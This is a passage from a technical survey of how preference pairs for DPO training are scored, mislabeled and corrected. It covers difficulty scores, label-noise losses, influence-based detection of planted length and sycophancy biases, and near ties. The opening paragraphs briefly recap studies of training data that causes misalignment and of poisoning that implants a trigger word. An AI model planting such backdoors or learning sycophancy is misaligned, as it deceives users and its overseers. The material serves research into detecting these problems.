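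The tests by Paulo and colleagues are more informative because all the advice was bad and there was no obvious group to recover. Paulo and colleagues also tested whether one model's ranking works for another. Removing examples by another model's scores usually changed Olmo's misalignment rate less than removing them by Olmo's own scores. This retraining result supports the earlier suggestion that an example's value depends on the model, although the examples were demonstrations, not preference pairs. They could not explain what made an example influential. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence.

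Planting examples makes attribution easier. The researcher knows that a cause exists and has put it in a limited set of examples, which often share a word or a topic. The rest of the data doesn't teach the behavior, so no other examples can take over when the planted ones are removed. The change in behavior is also large. In the 2025 experiments, the trigger word had no effect on models trained on clean data but worked more than 99% of the time after poisoning. A behavior that wasn't planted may increase by only a few percentage points.

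Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested something between the two. They removed every sentence they could find with a given naturally occurring property, and trained small language models with and without those sentences. They then tested influence functions only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For the largest model trained on general text, the share of relevant sentences among the ten highest-ranked was 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A plain word search found the reflexives perfectly. Many of the other top-ranked sentences offered partial evidence, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", so counting them as errors would be too strict. Each model came from a single seed, so the exact percentages may not be stable.

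Facts were much harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues studied 3,221 facts, each connecting two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appear together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of these facts. When the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both things, and many that mentioned only one, only 261 of the facts disappeared. The model could apparently infer the others from related text or general patterns. The same may be true of habits like flattery, which Rosser and Lee's filtering of Olmo 3 data mostly failed to remove. For such a behavior, there may be no list of examples responsible for it to check a ranking against, which would leave retraining as the only way to judge the ranking.

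## Measuring how difficult a pair is

A difficulty score ranks preference pairs by how hard it is to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. Unlike an attribution score, it doesn't measure a pair's effect on a particular behavior. Researchers often use difficulty scores to decide which pairs to keep. Different scores rank the same pairs quite differently, partly because a pair that is hard for a judge may be easy for the model in training.

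### Scores from a judge or a reward model

The judge score gap is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Pairs with a small gap count as hard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by this gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The model learned the small-gap pairs more slowly and separated their chosen and rejected responses less, so on average the gap predicts how quickly DPO fits a pair.

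A gap of zero can mean that the responses are equally good, or that the judge missed an error in one of them. If the same ratings also determine which response is chosen, as in UltraFeedback Binarized, the gap is never negative, so it can't be used to identify pairs that GPT-4 ranked backwards.

A separate reward model provides a more independent check. Its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one is called the external margin, a term that also covers the judge's gap. This difference can be negative. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20 to 30% of the pairs in popular datasets, the reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some of these pairs are surely mislabeled, but reward models make mistakes too. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used one strong reward model to select the pairs with the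 largest margin among several responses, then scored them with a second model of similar benchmark accuracy, which gave some of them only a small margin.

### Scores from a model trained on preferences

Developers can compute the implicit reward margin m using a different model from the one they plan to train. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs and used it to score the whole dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a published DPO model and its SFT checkpoint, which avoids even that short training run. But a published model may already have been trained on some of the pairs, which would make them look easy.

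Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model, but only a weak one between implicit and external margins. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by validation loss and similarly found that GPT-4's rating gap, the reward model's margin and response length hardly differed between easy and difficult pairs.

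Researchers also disagree about which margins count as difficult. The weight σ(−m) increases as the margin m falls, so pairs with negative margins have the most weight. Qi and colleagues argue that a pair teaches the most when its margin is near zero because its weight is largest there, but this is true only if no margin is negative. They acknowledge that a negative margin suggests a reversed preference, yet they rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs most likely to be reversed rank as the hardest. Ranking by the absolute value would put near ties first.

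Length also affects the margin. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long responses tend to have larger margins in both directions. Qi and colleagues selected a tenth of the data, and the chosen responses in that subset averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset. Dividing each response's reward by its number of tokens reduces this effect but made their selection slightly worse.

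A large margin doesn't mean that the model finds the chosen response more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define the starting gap as

c = log( π_ref(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) )

and prove that the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one only if m ≥ βc, or equivalently if the loss is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 30, which is not unusual for long responses, the margin has to reach 3 and the loss has to fall to 0.05. When they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched by the time validation loss was lowest. The margin measures progress from the starting point, and c measures how far the model had to go. Since c depends only on the reference model, it can serve as a difficulty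 score without any preference training. Pairs that were hard to learn in this sense were much longer than easy ones.

Margins also depend on what else the model has learned. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective, sorted held-out pairs by their per-token margins, and then trained it on a second objective. When they trained on honesty and then instruction-following, the margins of the easiest quarter of the honesty pairs grew by 1.03 on average, but those of the hardest quarter grew by only 0.02. When they trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness, the margins of the easiest quarter of the helpfulness pairs fell the most.

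### Validation loss and learned step

A model can memorize a wrong label, so a mislabeled pair can have a large margin. Held-out validation loss avoids this by scoring each pair with models that never trained on it. Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and computed the DPO loss of each pair under the model that hadn't seen it. They did this three times, training six models in total, and averaged each pair's three losses. For a single model, the loss −log σ(m) ranks pairs in the reverse order of the implicit margin m, so validation loss measures the same thing without the effect of memorization.

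A held-out pair's learned step is the earliest training step after which its margin stays above 0.4, the threshold Gao and colleagues use. At their β, reaching that margin takes a shift of 40 in the log-probability ratio. That is about 0.1 per token for a pair of 400-token responses but about 2 per token for a pair of 20-token responses, so some short pairs may count as hard only because they are short.

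### Agreement among annotators

If several people label the same pair, the share α who prefer the chosen response measures how difficult the pair is for humans. This measure is rough when there are few annotators. For example, if 70% of people would prefer one response, five random annotators will all choose it about 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have one annotator per pair or publish only the majority's choice, so α is usually unavailable.

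Agreement and the implicit margin would match under ideal conditions. Chen and colleagues work out what perfect DPO training would produce if the data contained the true α for every pair, and their result simplifies to

m = log( α / (1 − α) )

An even split gives a margin of zero, and 90% agreement gives 2.2. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to about 60% agreement, so a perfectly trained model would never "learn" a pair on which people split 55 to 45. The learned step would rate that pair as extremely difficult, even though it contains almost nothing to learn.

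A low margin can also reflect a real division of opinion. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two small models on data in which a majority and a minority had different preferences. During DPO, the margins of the majority's pairs grew, while those of the minority's pairs stayed negative and fell further, even though the minority's labels correctly recorded what those people preferred.

Here is what each score costs for a dataset of N pairs:

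| Score | Cost |
|---|---|
| Judge score gap | 2N ratings, or nothing if the dataset includes them |
| Reward model's margin | 2N forward passes |
| Implicit reward margin | 4N forward passes, plus a short DPO run if no suitable model exists |
| Validation loss | Six DPO runs on half the data each, plus 8N forward passes |
| Learned step | At least two DPO runs, with every held-out pair scored after each update |
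| Annotator agreement | Several human labels for each pair |

Scoring pairs can take significant time even when it uses only forward passes. Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score a dataset of 77,000 pairs, select a tenth of them and train on that tenth. Training on the full dataset took 126 minutes. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, scoring took about 70 of the 83 minutes. The validation-loss method of Gao and colleagues takes about 8 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the final training run.

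### Data maps

The idea of sorting examples by how a model learns them is older than DPO. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained classifiers for several epochs (passes over the data) and recorded the probability p_e that the model gave to the correct label of an example after each epoch e. Two numbers summarize each example:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability s = √( (1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)² )

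E is the number of epochs. Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a data map. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them easy to learn. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Those with high variability are "ambiguous". Making a map takes one full training run, and the coordinates were fairly stable across random seeds, with correlations of at least 0.75.

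The hard region often contains label errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and retrained. The flipped examples moved toward low confidence, and a simple classifier that used only confidence separated them perfectly from the clean ones. They ran the same kind of classifier on the original labels of SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. When two of the researchers relabeled a sample by hand, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. For WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

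The classifier got its perfect score on a test where only easy examples had been flipped, so the score doesn't show whether it can tell a wrong label from a correct label on a hard example. The 76% also includes ambiguous labels as well as wrong ones.

A preference pair fits this scheme because it has two possible labels, and the model's probability for the given label is σ(m), where m is the margin. The pair's confidence is the average of σ(m) over saved checkpoints, and a pair whose margin stays well below zero falls in the hard region. However, the scheme differs in three ways when applied to preference pairs.

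DPO runs are short. Gao and colleagues trained for one epoch and Deng and colleagues for two, so a pair's probability has to be measured at checkpoints within an epoch, while the model is still learning. Variability across those checkpoints can't distinguish a steady rise from fluctuation. A pair whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 has the same mean and spread as one whose probability goes from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6.

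Second, a near tie fits none of the three types. Every pair starts DPO with σ(m) = 0.5, and a pair whose responses are nearly alike stays there, which gives it middling confidence and low variability. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues trained only on pairs with margins near zero, the loss soon leveled off at a high value.

Third, an "ambiguous" example on a data map is one on which the model's probability keeps changing, whereas an ambiguous preference pair is one on which reasonable judges disagree or barely prefer either response. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that on SNLI, agreement among annotators closely followed the model's confidence, and variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known. Low or middling confidence is therefore a better starting point than high variability for finding pairs that divide human judges.

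### Why models learn pairs in a stable order

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that difficulty scores measure something real. They held out 300 pairs from UltraFeedback Binarized and trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the rest. In all 40 runs, the models learned the held-out pairs in a similar order. For each model, the pairs' average learned step and average validation loss had a rank correlation between 0.923 and 0.934, so validation loss can replace learned step and takes less compute to measure.

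These correlations are slightly inflated because both scores come from the same margin, and a pair that crosses 0.4 early has more time to build up a low loss. Averaging over ten runs also removes noise that a ranking based on three splits would still contain.

Gao and colleagues conclude that some examples are inherently harder than others. But all 40 runs used data from the same source, so the stable order in which the model learned the examples could reflect the mix of pairs in that source. Suppose a dataset has 90 pairs that favor the shorter answer and 10 that favor the longer one. Any random half will have roughly 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second, so in every run the model will learn to prefer short answers and will learn the exceptions last. If most pairs favored the longer answer instead, the model would learn those same 10 pairs first.

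Some of the hardest pairs in another of their datasets look like exceptions of this kind. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response giggles and gushes while the chosen one simply answers. One of the hardest pairs has a prompt that asks for "yes", "no" or "impossible to say". The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen one gushes about the World Cup without picking an option. The label is probably wrong, but the pair is also hard because so many others teach the model to avoid gushing. Pairs around the point where adding harder ones began to hurt performance were correctly labeled, but their tasks, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino, were difficult for a 7-billion-parameter model.

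A more direct test is to train on the hard pairs alone. Deng and colleagues did this with the pairs that had the most negative implicit margins, which should be the hardest. The loss fell as quickly as it did for the pairs with the most positive margins. The model learned these preferences easily without the rest of the data, which conflicted with them.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in an earlier paper on classification, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure an example's difficulty by how much its text helps a particular type of model predict the label after fine-tuning on a particular distribution of data. They point out that "That was great!" could differ in difficulty between restaurant reviews and film reviews. Correlations between models' difficulty scores were above 0.80 on SNLI but 0.40 to 0.65 on a test of grammar, so a stable ranking across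 models on one dataset doesn't guarantee one on another.

### Five pairs and three scores

The five pairs below are invented. The judge rates responses from 1 to 5 and played no part in the labeling. The validation losses correspond to margins of 2, 0, −1.5, −1.5 and −2.

| Pair | Label | Judge score gap | Validation loss | Annotators who agree with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win: a correct answer chosen over nonsense | Right | 3 | 0.13 | 10 of 10 |
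| Near tie: one of two equally good birthday poems | Arbitrary | 0 | 0.69 | 5 of 10 |
| Swapped label: a recipe without quantities chosen over a complete one | Wrong | −2 | 1.70 | 1 of 10 |
| Subtle factual error: a plain, correct answer chosen over a fuller one with the wrong drug dose | Right | −2 | 1.70 | 1 of 10 |
| Long against short: a one-word answer chosen over an essay, when the prompt asked for one word | Right | −1 | 2.13 | 9 of 10 |

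The three scores agree on the clear win but mostly disagree on the other pairs. The near tie is the hardest pair by the absolute size of the judge's gap, but only the fourth hardest by validation loss. The last pair has the highest validation loss because the model has learned from other pairs that longer answers are better. Deleting it as a probable label error would remove a correct label that nine out of ten people support.

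Annotator agreement solves the problem for that pair, but not for the drug-dose pair. The judge, the model and nearly all the annotators missed the dose error and preferred the fuller answer, so this pair has exactly the same scores as the recipe pair with the swapped label. Relabeling both would correct the recipe pair but teach the model the wrong dose.

Combining scores doesn't solve this either. Deng and colleagues convert each margin into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the label is right, and combine two of them as

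p = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

The formula assumes that the two sources make independent mistakes. If a reward model and a language model both favor long, confident answers, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the combined score will be more certain than either source without being more accurate. Someone still has to look up the correct dose to distinguish the recipe pair from the drug dose pair.

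## Ambiguous and mislabeled pairs

A dataset's hardest pairs include those with wrong labels, near ties, and questions on which people hold different values. Reversing a wrong label improves the data, and for a pair about drug doses, a medical reference can settle which label is right. In a near tie, such as two equally good birthday poems, either label is acceptable. When people disagree about values, such as whether a model should joke about religion, either label can reflect an honest judgment, and "correcting" it means taking a side.

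One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but more labels can help. If five new annotators contradict the original label, it was probably a mistake, unless they share a blind spot, as with the drug dose. Near ties and disagreements about values both split annotators, but people with different values will probably give the same answers a week later, while someone judging a near tie may not.

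*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how reliably we can tell whether a single label has been reversed. Suppose we know the true margin d, so that a share σ(d) of annotators would pick the better response, and we have one label that may have been reversed. If a reversal is as likely as not, even the best possible detection rule is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is about 5% at a margin of 3 and 50% for an exact tie.

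### How common errors and disagreements are

The most direct way to estimate the rate of wrong labels is to have people recheck a random sample. Min and colleagues did this for 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found 13 wrong labels, 69 right ones and 18 ties. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be from about 8% to 21%.

Reward models can check many more pairs. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found that a reward model's preferences contradicted the labels of 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs. *RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to direct human annotators to the pairs that most need them, reports that its model's preferences contradicted 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% of those in TL;DR. *When Data is the Algorithm* found fewer contradictions in a code dataset, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error makes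 the worse answer easy to spot.

These rates overstate the share of wrong labels. A reward model usually scores one response higher even when the two are equally good, so it should contradict about half of the labels on ties. Min and colleagues found 13 errors and 18 ties per 100 pairs in the sample they checked. The errors plus half of the ties make 22, which is close to the rates from reward models. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that many contradicted labels are arbitrary rather than wrong.

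Measuring disagreement takes several annotators per pair, as in the MultiPref dataset. Cho and colleagues sorted 10,461 of its pairs by how the annotators had voted. The annotators were unanimous on 42%, were divided on 46%, and mostly voted for a tie on 12%. These figures don't show how much of the division came from values and how much from carelessness. Better training doesn't remove all disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that some pairs were still too subjective or dependent on context for a confident choice, even when trained annotators followed a structured procedure.

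### What a wrong label does

Let u be the margin in favor of the response that is actually better. Suppose the model has learned a distinction well, so that u = 3 for every pair that expresses it. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.05. In a mislabeled pair, the margin in favor of the response labeled as better is −3, which gives the pair a weight of 0.95, so it cancels the effect of about twenty correctly labeled pairs.

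If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the average push toward the better response is proportional to

(1 − ε) σ(−u) − ε σ(u) = 1 − ε − σ(u)

With a flip rate of 20%, the push starts at 0.3 instead of 0.5, falls to zero at u = ln 4 (about 1.39), and is negative beyond that. For a flip rate of ε, it reaches zero at u = ln((1 − ε) / ε). Random errors therefore limit how strongly the model prefers the better response, but they don't reverse the preference unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

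If annotators all prefer the same response but 20% of the labels are flipped at random, perfect DPO training reaches the same margin as it would if 80% of annotators preferred one response and 20% the other. DPO therefore trains the model the same way whether the 20% are random mistakes or an accurate record of a minority view.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't memorize individual labels and that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the error rate depend on the pair. If annotators like long answers, they might mislabel 60% of the pairs where the better answer is short and 5% of the others. The model would then learn to prefer the worse answer in the first group, even though most labels in the dataset are right.

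### Correcting the loss

Two common remedies change the DPO loss without trying to identify the wrong labels. Write L(c, r) for the loss with the labels as given and L(r, c) for the loss with the two responses swapped. Label smoothing adds a little of the swapped loss, and noise correction, in the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), subtracts it:

L_smoothed = (1 − ε) L(c, r) + ε L(r, c)

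L_corrected = [ (1 − ε) L(c, r) − ε L(r, c) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Papers don't name these losses consistently. Luo and colleagues call the smoothed loss cDPO and the corrected one rDPO, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the smoothed formula under the name rDPO. Readers can tell which loss a formula describes by the sign between its two terms.

The table gives the weight of a pair under each loss when ε is 0.2. A negative weight means that training narrows the margin.

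| Margin m | DPO | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Smoothing gives every pair a target margin, here 1.39, which stops the model from fitting any label too confidently. But its weight, 1 − ε − σ(m), equals the average push under random flips, so smoothing clean labels has the same average effect as flipping a share ε of them. Smoothing labels that already contain errors weakens the average push further. If 20% of the labels are wrong and ε is also 20%, the result is equivalent to a flip rate of 32%.

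Noise correction removes the bias. When we average the corrected loss over right and wrong labels, the swapped terms cancel and leave the DPO loss on clean labels. With a flip rate ε of 0.2 and u = 3, for example, the right labels contribute 0.8 × 0.38 to the gradient and the wrong ones contribute 0.2 × 1.29 in the opposite direction. The difference is 0.05, the same as for clean data. But a pair's weight never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), which is one third here, so training keeps widening every margin, including those of wrong labels that the model has memorized. The developer also has to know the flip rate.

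Luo and colleagues tested both remedies by flipping known shares of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave both methods the true flip rate. They also tested two methods that treat each pair differently:

- **RW-DPO**, their own method, gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models its probability as wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m). Labels that the model agrees with keep w = 1. Those it clearly contradicts get a lower value, and w = 0 reverses the label.
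- **PLC-DPO**, from Cho and colleagues, compares a pair's margin with a running average. It mixes the ordinary loss, the swapped loss and a loss that discourages any large margin, in proportions that depend on whether the pair looks correct, reversed or tied.

The table shows how often a reward model scored each model's answers higher than those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three seeds.

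| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise correction | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as expected from the arithmetic. Noise correction recovered part of the lost performance. Gao and colleagues tried smoothing on UltraFeedback without adding label errors, assuming that 60% of the labels were right, and their win rates changed by less than one point.

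Wrong labels don't seem to hurt RW-DPO or PLC-DPO, even though neither method found most of them. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO applied no more of its correction to flipped pairs than expected by chance, yet it performed just as well. Cho and colleagues report better separation in their own experiments, with an AUC of 0.731. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so much of their advantage must come from something other than repairing flipped labels, such as keeping the model from fitting all the labels too closely.

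In a simulation where annotators made mistakes only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of the wrong labels and flagged fewer than 1% of the right ones. The language model's margins separated right from wrong labels much less clearly.

Smoothing makes more sense when labels record real disagreement. If a share α of annotators preferred the chosen response, a developer can set ε to 1 − α for that pair alone, so that the target margin matches the vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses vote shares from datasets with at least two judges per response. Some of its judges are reward models trained for different objectives. Vote shares prevent a narrow majority from looking like a consensus, but someone in a 20% minority still gets a model that mostly follows the other 80%.

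### Finding biased labels with influence scores

Random flips are a convenient test, but annotators' real mistakes often follow a pattern. Min and colleagues studied two such biases, one toward long answers and one toward sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. They planted each bias in a separate set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

To plant a length bias, Min and colleagues relabeled 20% of the pairs so that the longer response always won. The longer response had already won most of these comparisons, so this changed only 6.56% of all the labels. To plant a sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic every response was from 1 to 5. They swapped the labels when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one, but by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels. The models' ratings had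 a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 between two humans.

They then trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each dataset and calculated how each training pair affected the model's loss on the validation pairs described earlier, in which the better response was concise or free of flattery. They treated pairs that raised this loss as suspicious. The table shows each method's AUC for distinguishing planted labels from unaltered ones.

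| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The reward model's confidence, a difficulty score, detected biased labels only a little better than chance. Influence scores detected them better than confidence did, and better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to pick the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length-biased labels and 14.8% more of the sycophantic ones than GPT-4o did.

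Even with an AUC of 0.8, reviewers would have to check many unaltered pairs. To catch 80% of the length-biased labels, the method would also flag 34% of the unaltered pairs, so only about one in seven flagged pairs would have a planted error. For sycophancy, it would be about one in sixteen. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors, since the original labels also contained mistakes.

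The validation set's content mattered more than its size. Fifty validation pairs were enough to detect the biases, but taking them from a different dataset reduced the AUC to 0.620.

Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after reversing the most suspicious labels. Reversing 9.84% of the labels in the length experiment raised accuracy on validation pairs with a shorter chosen response from 49.9% to 64.1%, and lowered it on pairs with a longer chosen response from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The reward model trained without any planted labels also scored 49%. Reversing the labels changed how length affected the reward model's scores, but the experiment doesn't show that the scores reflected quality any better.

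The check on real data is more persuasive. Human annotators found that 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs in the original dataset had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But 38 of the suspicious pairs had the right label and 15 were ties. Reversing all 100 would correct 47 labels and spoil 38, so a list like this is more useful for choosing pairs for people to recheck than for reversing labels automatically.

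### Guiding a labeler who has different priorities

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert labeler, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs, and a less skilled one, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both see the same ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which score each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler prefers the response with the higher weighted sum. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. One version of Bob uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

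Suppose one answer scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, another scores 3 for both, and the other ratings are equal. Counting only the ratings that differ, Alice gives the first answer 3.83 and the second 2.13. Bob gives them 7.4 and 12.3, so he picks the wordier answer.

The method trains a reward model on Bob's labels and calculates how each of his pairs influences the model's loss on Alice's labels. It splits Bob's pairs at the median influence score into a helpful half and a harmful half, then fits a linear classifier to tell the halves apart by their differences in ratings. The classifier's weights become Bob's new weights.

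Across five versions of Bob, average agreement with Alice started at about 73% and rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's average accuracy rose by 2.2%. When Min and colleagues instead chose the two halves by distance from Alice's pairs, Bob's labels got worse.

The simulation is much simpler than real supervision. Real experts and novices would also disagree about how correct an answer is, and a person can't adopt new weights as easily as a program can. The method takes Alice's priorities as the standard, so if Bob simply valued thoroughness more than she did, it would override a legitimate preference.

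### When reversing labels helps

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain why the hardest pairs lower a model's performance. They sorted a dataset by validation loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained on the pairs from easy to hard. Performance still fell when training reached the hard pairs. They conclude that label errors are not the main cause.

This test used one model, Mistral 7B, and Argilla's mix of about 7,000 pairs, which Gao and colleagues describe as high-quality. Reversing a whole group also helps only if most of its labels are wrong. If 30% of the hard labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong, and performance would suffer even if the original errors had done real damage. The result is good evidence against the idea that most of these hard pairs were mislabeled, but it shows little about how much harm the mislabeled ones did.

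Gao and colleagues also reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model contradicted. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B, but gains this small could be noise.

Reversal worked better in *RLTHF*, which reports higher win rates after reversing labels in Anthropic's data and TL;DR that conflicted with its model's rankings. Both datasets come from human annotators and probably contain more errors than Argilla's. *RLTHF* also reversed only these conflicting labels, whereas a pair can be among the hardest 40% even if the model's ranking weakly agrees with its label. Swapping labels reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but the goal there was to change one behavior rather than to improve answers in general.

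A model that relabels its own training data can also reinforce its mistakes, because it will reverse correct labels that conflict with a bias it already has.

### Why near ties can make both responses less likely

The DPO margin can grow while both responses become less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has compared.

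The gradients show when this happens. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small training step on the pair changes those log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

If the responses have nothing in common, the dot product of their gradients, g_c · g_r, may be close to zero, in which case training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the responses are nearly identical, their gradients point in almost the same direction. With g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (1.1, 0.1), the chosen response changes by −0.10 and the rejected one by −0.12. Both become less likely, but the margin still grows by 0.02.

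However, responses of similar quality can have very different text. Two equally good poems, for example, may share hardly any words. Their gradients differ a lot, so DPO trains the model to favor the style of whichever poem happened to be labeled as preferred.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that displacement explains why near ties make poor training data. In the three-way split of UltraFeedback described earlier, the Llama 3 8B model trained on pairs with large rating gaps did best on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on pairs with small gaps did worst. About half of the dataset's pairs have ratings that differ by less than one point, so the problem could affect a lot of data.

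Pang and colleagues' other results don't fit the displacement explanation well. Pairs with small rating gaps tended to have less similar text, as measured by an embedding model, which should make displacement less likely. They attribute this result to the embedding model. They also tried three loss functions designed to prevent displacement, and all three scored below plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2. If displacement were the main problem, at least one should probably have helped.

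Ambiguous pairs may do harm because the label on a tie is arbitrary. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating. The Llama model's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were good and to 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral 7B improved slightly in both cases, so ties don't always do harm.

### Training differently on near ties

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the near ties but trains on them differently. It first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, ignoring the rejected ones. Since 0.5 is the smallest difference between ratings, these pairs are mostly exact ties. Imitation suits ties because it doesn't require the other response to be worse.

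| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but made Llama worse on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes from sorting the pairs, which helped even when the model trained on all of them with DPO. Fine-tuning on the near ties mainly improved the length-controlled score.

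The gain also depends heavily on which pairs count as near ties. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, 18,653 pairs went to the fine-tuning stage, and Llama's length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. A pair with a gap of one point apparently still contains a preference worth learning, which imitation discards.

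Cho and colleagues keep near ties too, but their method, PLC-DPO, discourages the model from strongly preferring either response. When they replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, which suggests that it handles arbitrary labels better. It was much worse at recognizing real ambiguity. On MultiPref, the average weight it gave to a tie was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most of them had called the pair a tie. These differences are statistically significant across thousands of pairs, but too small to show whether any particular pair is a tie.

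## Pruning experiments: keeping the easy or the hard pairs

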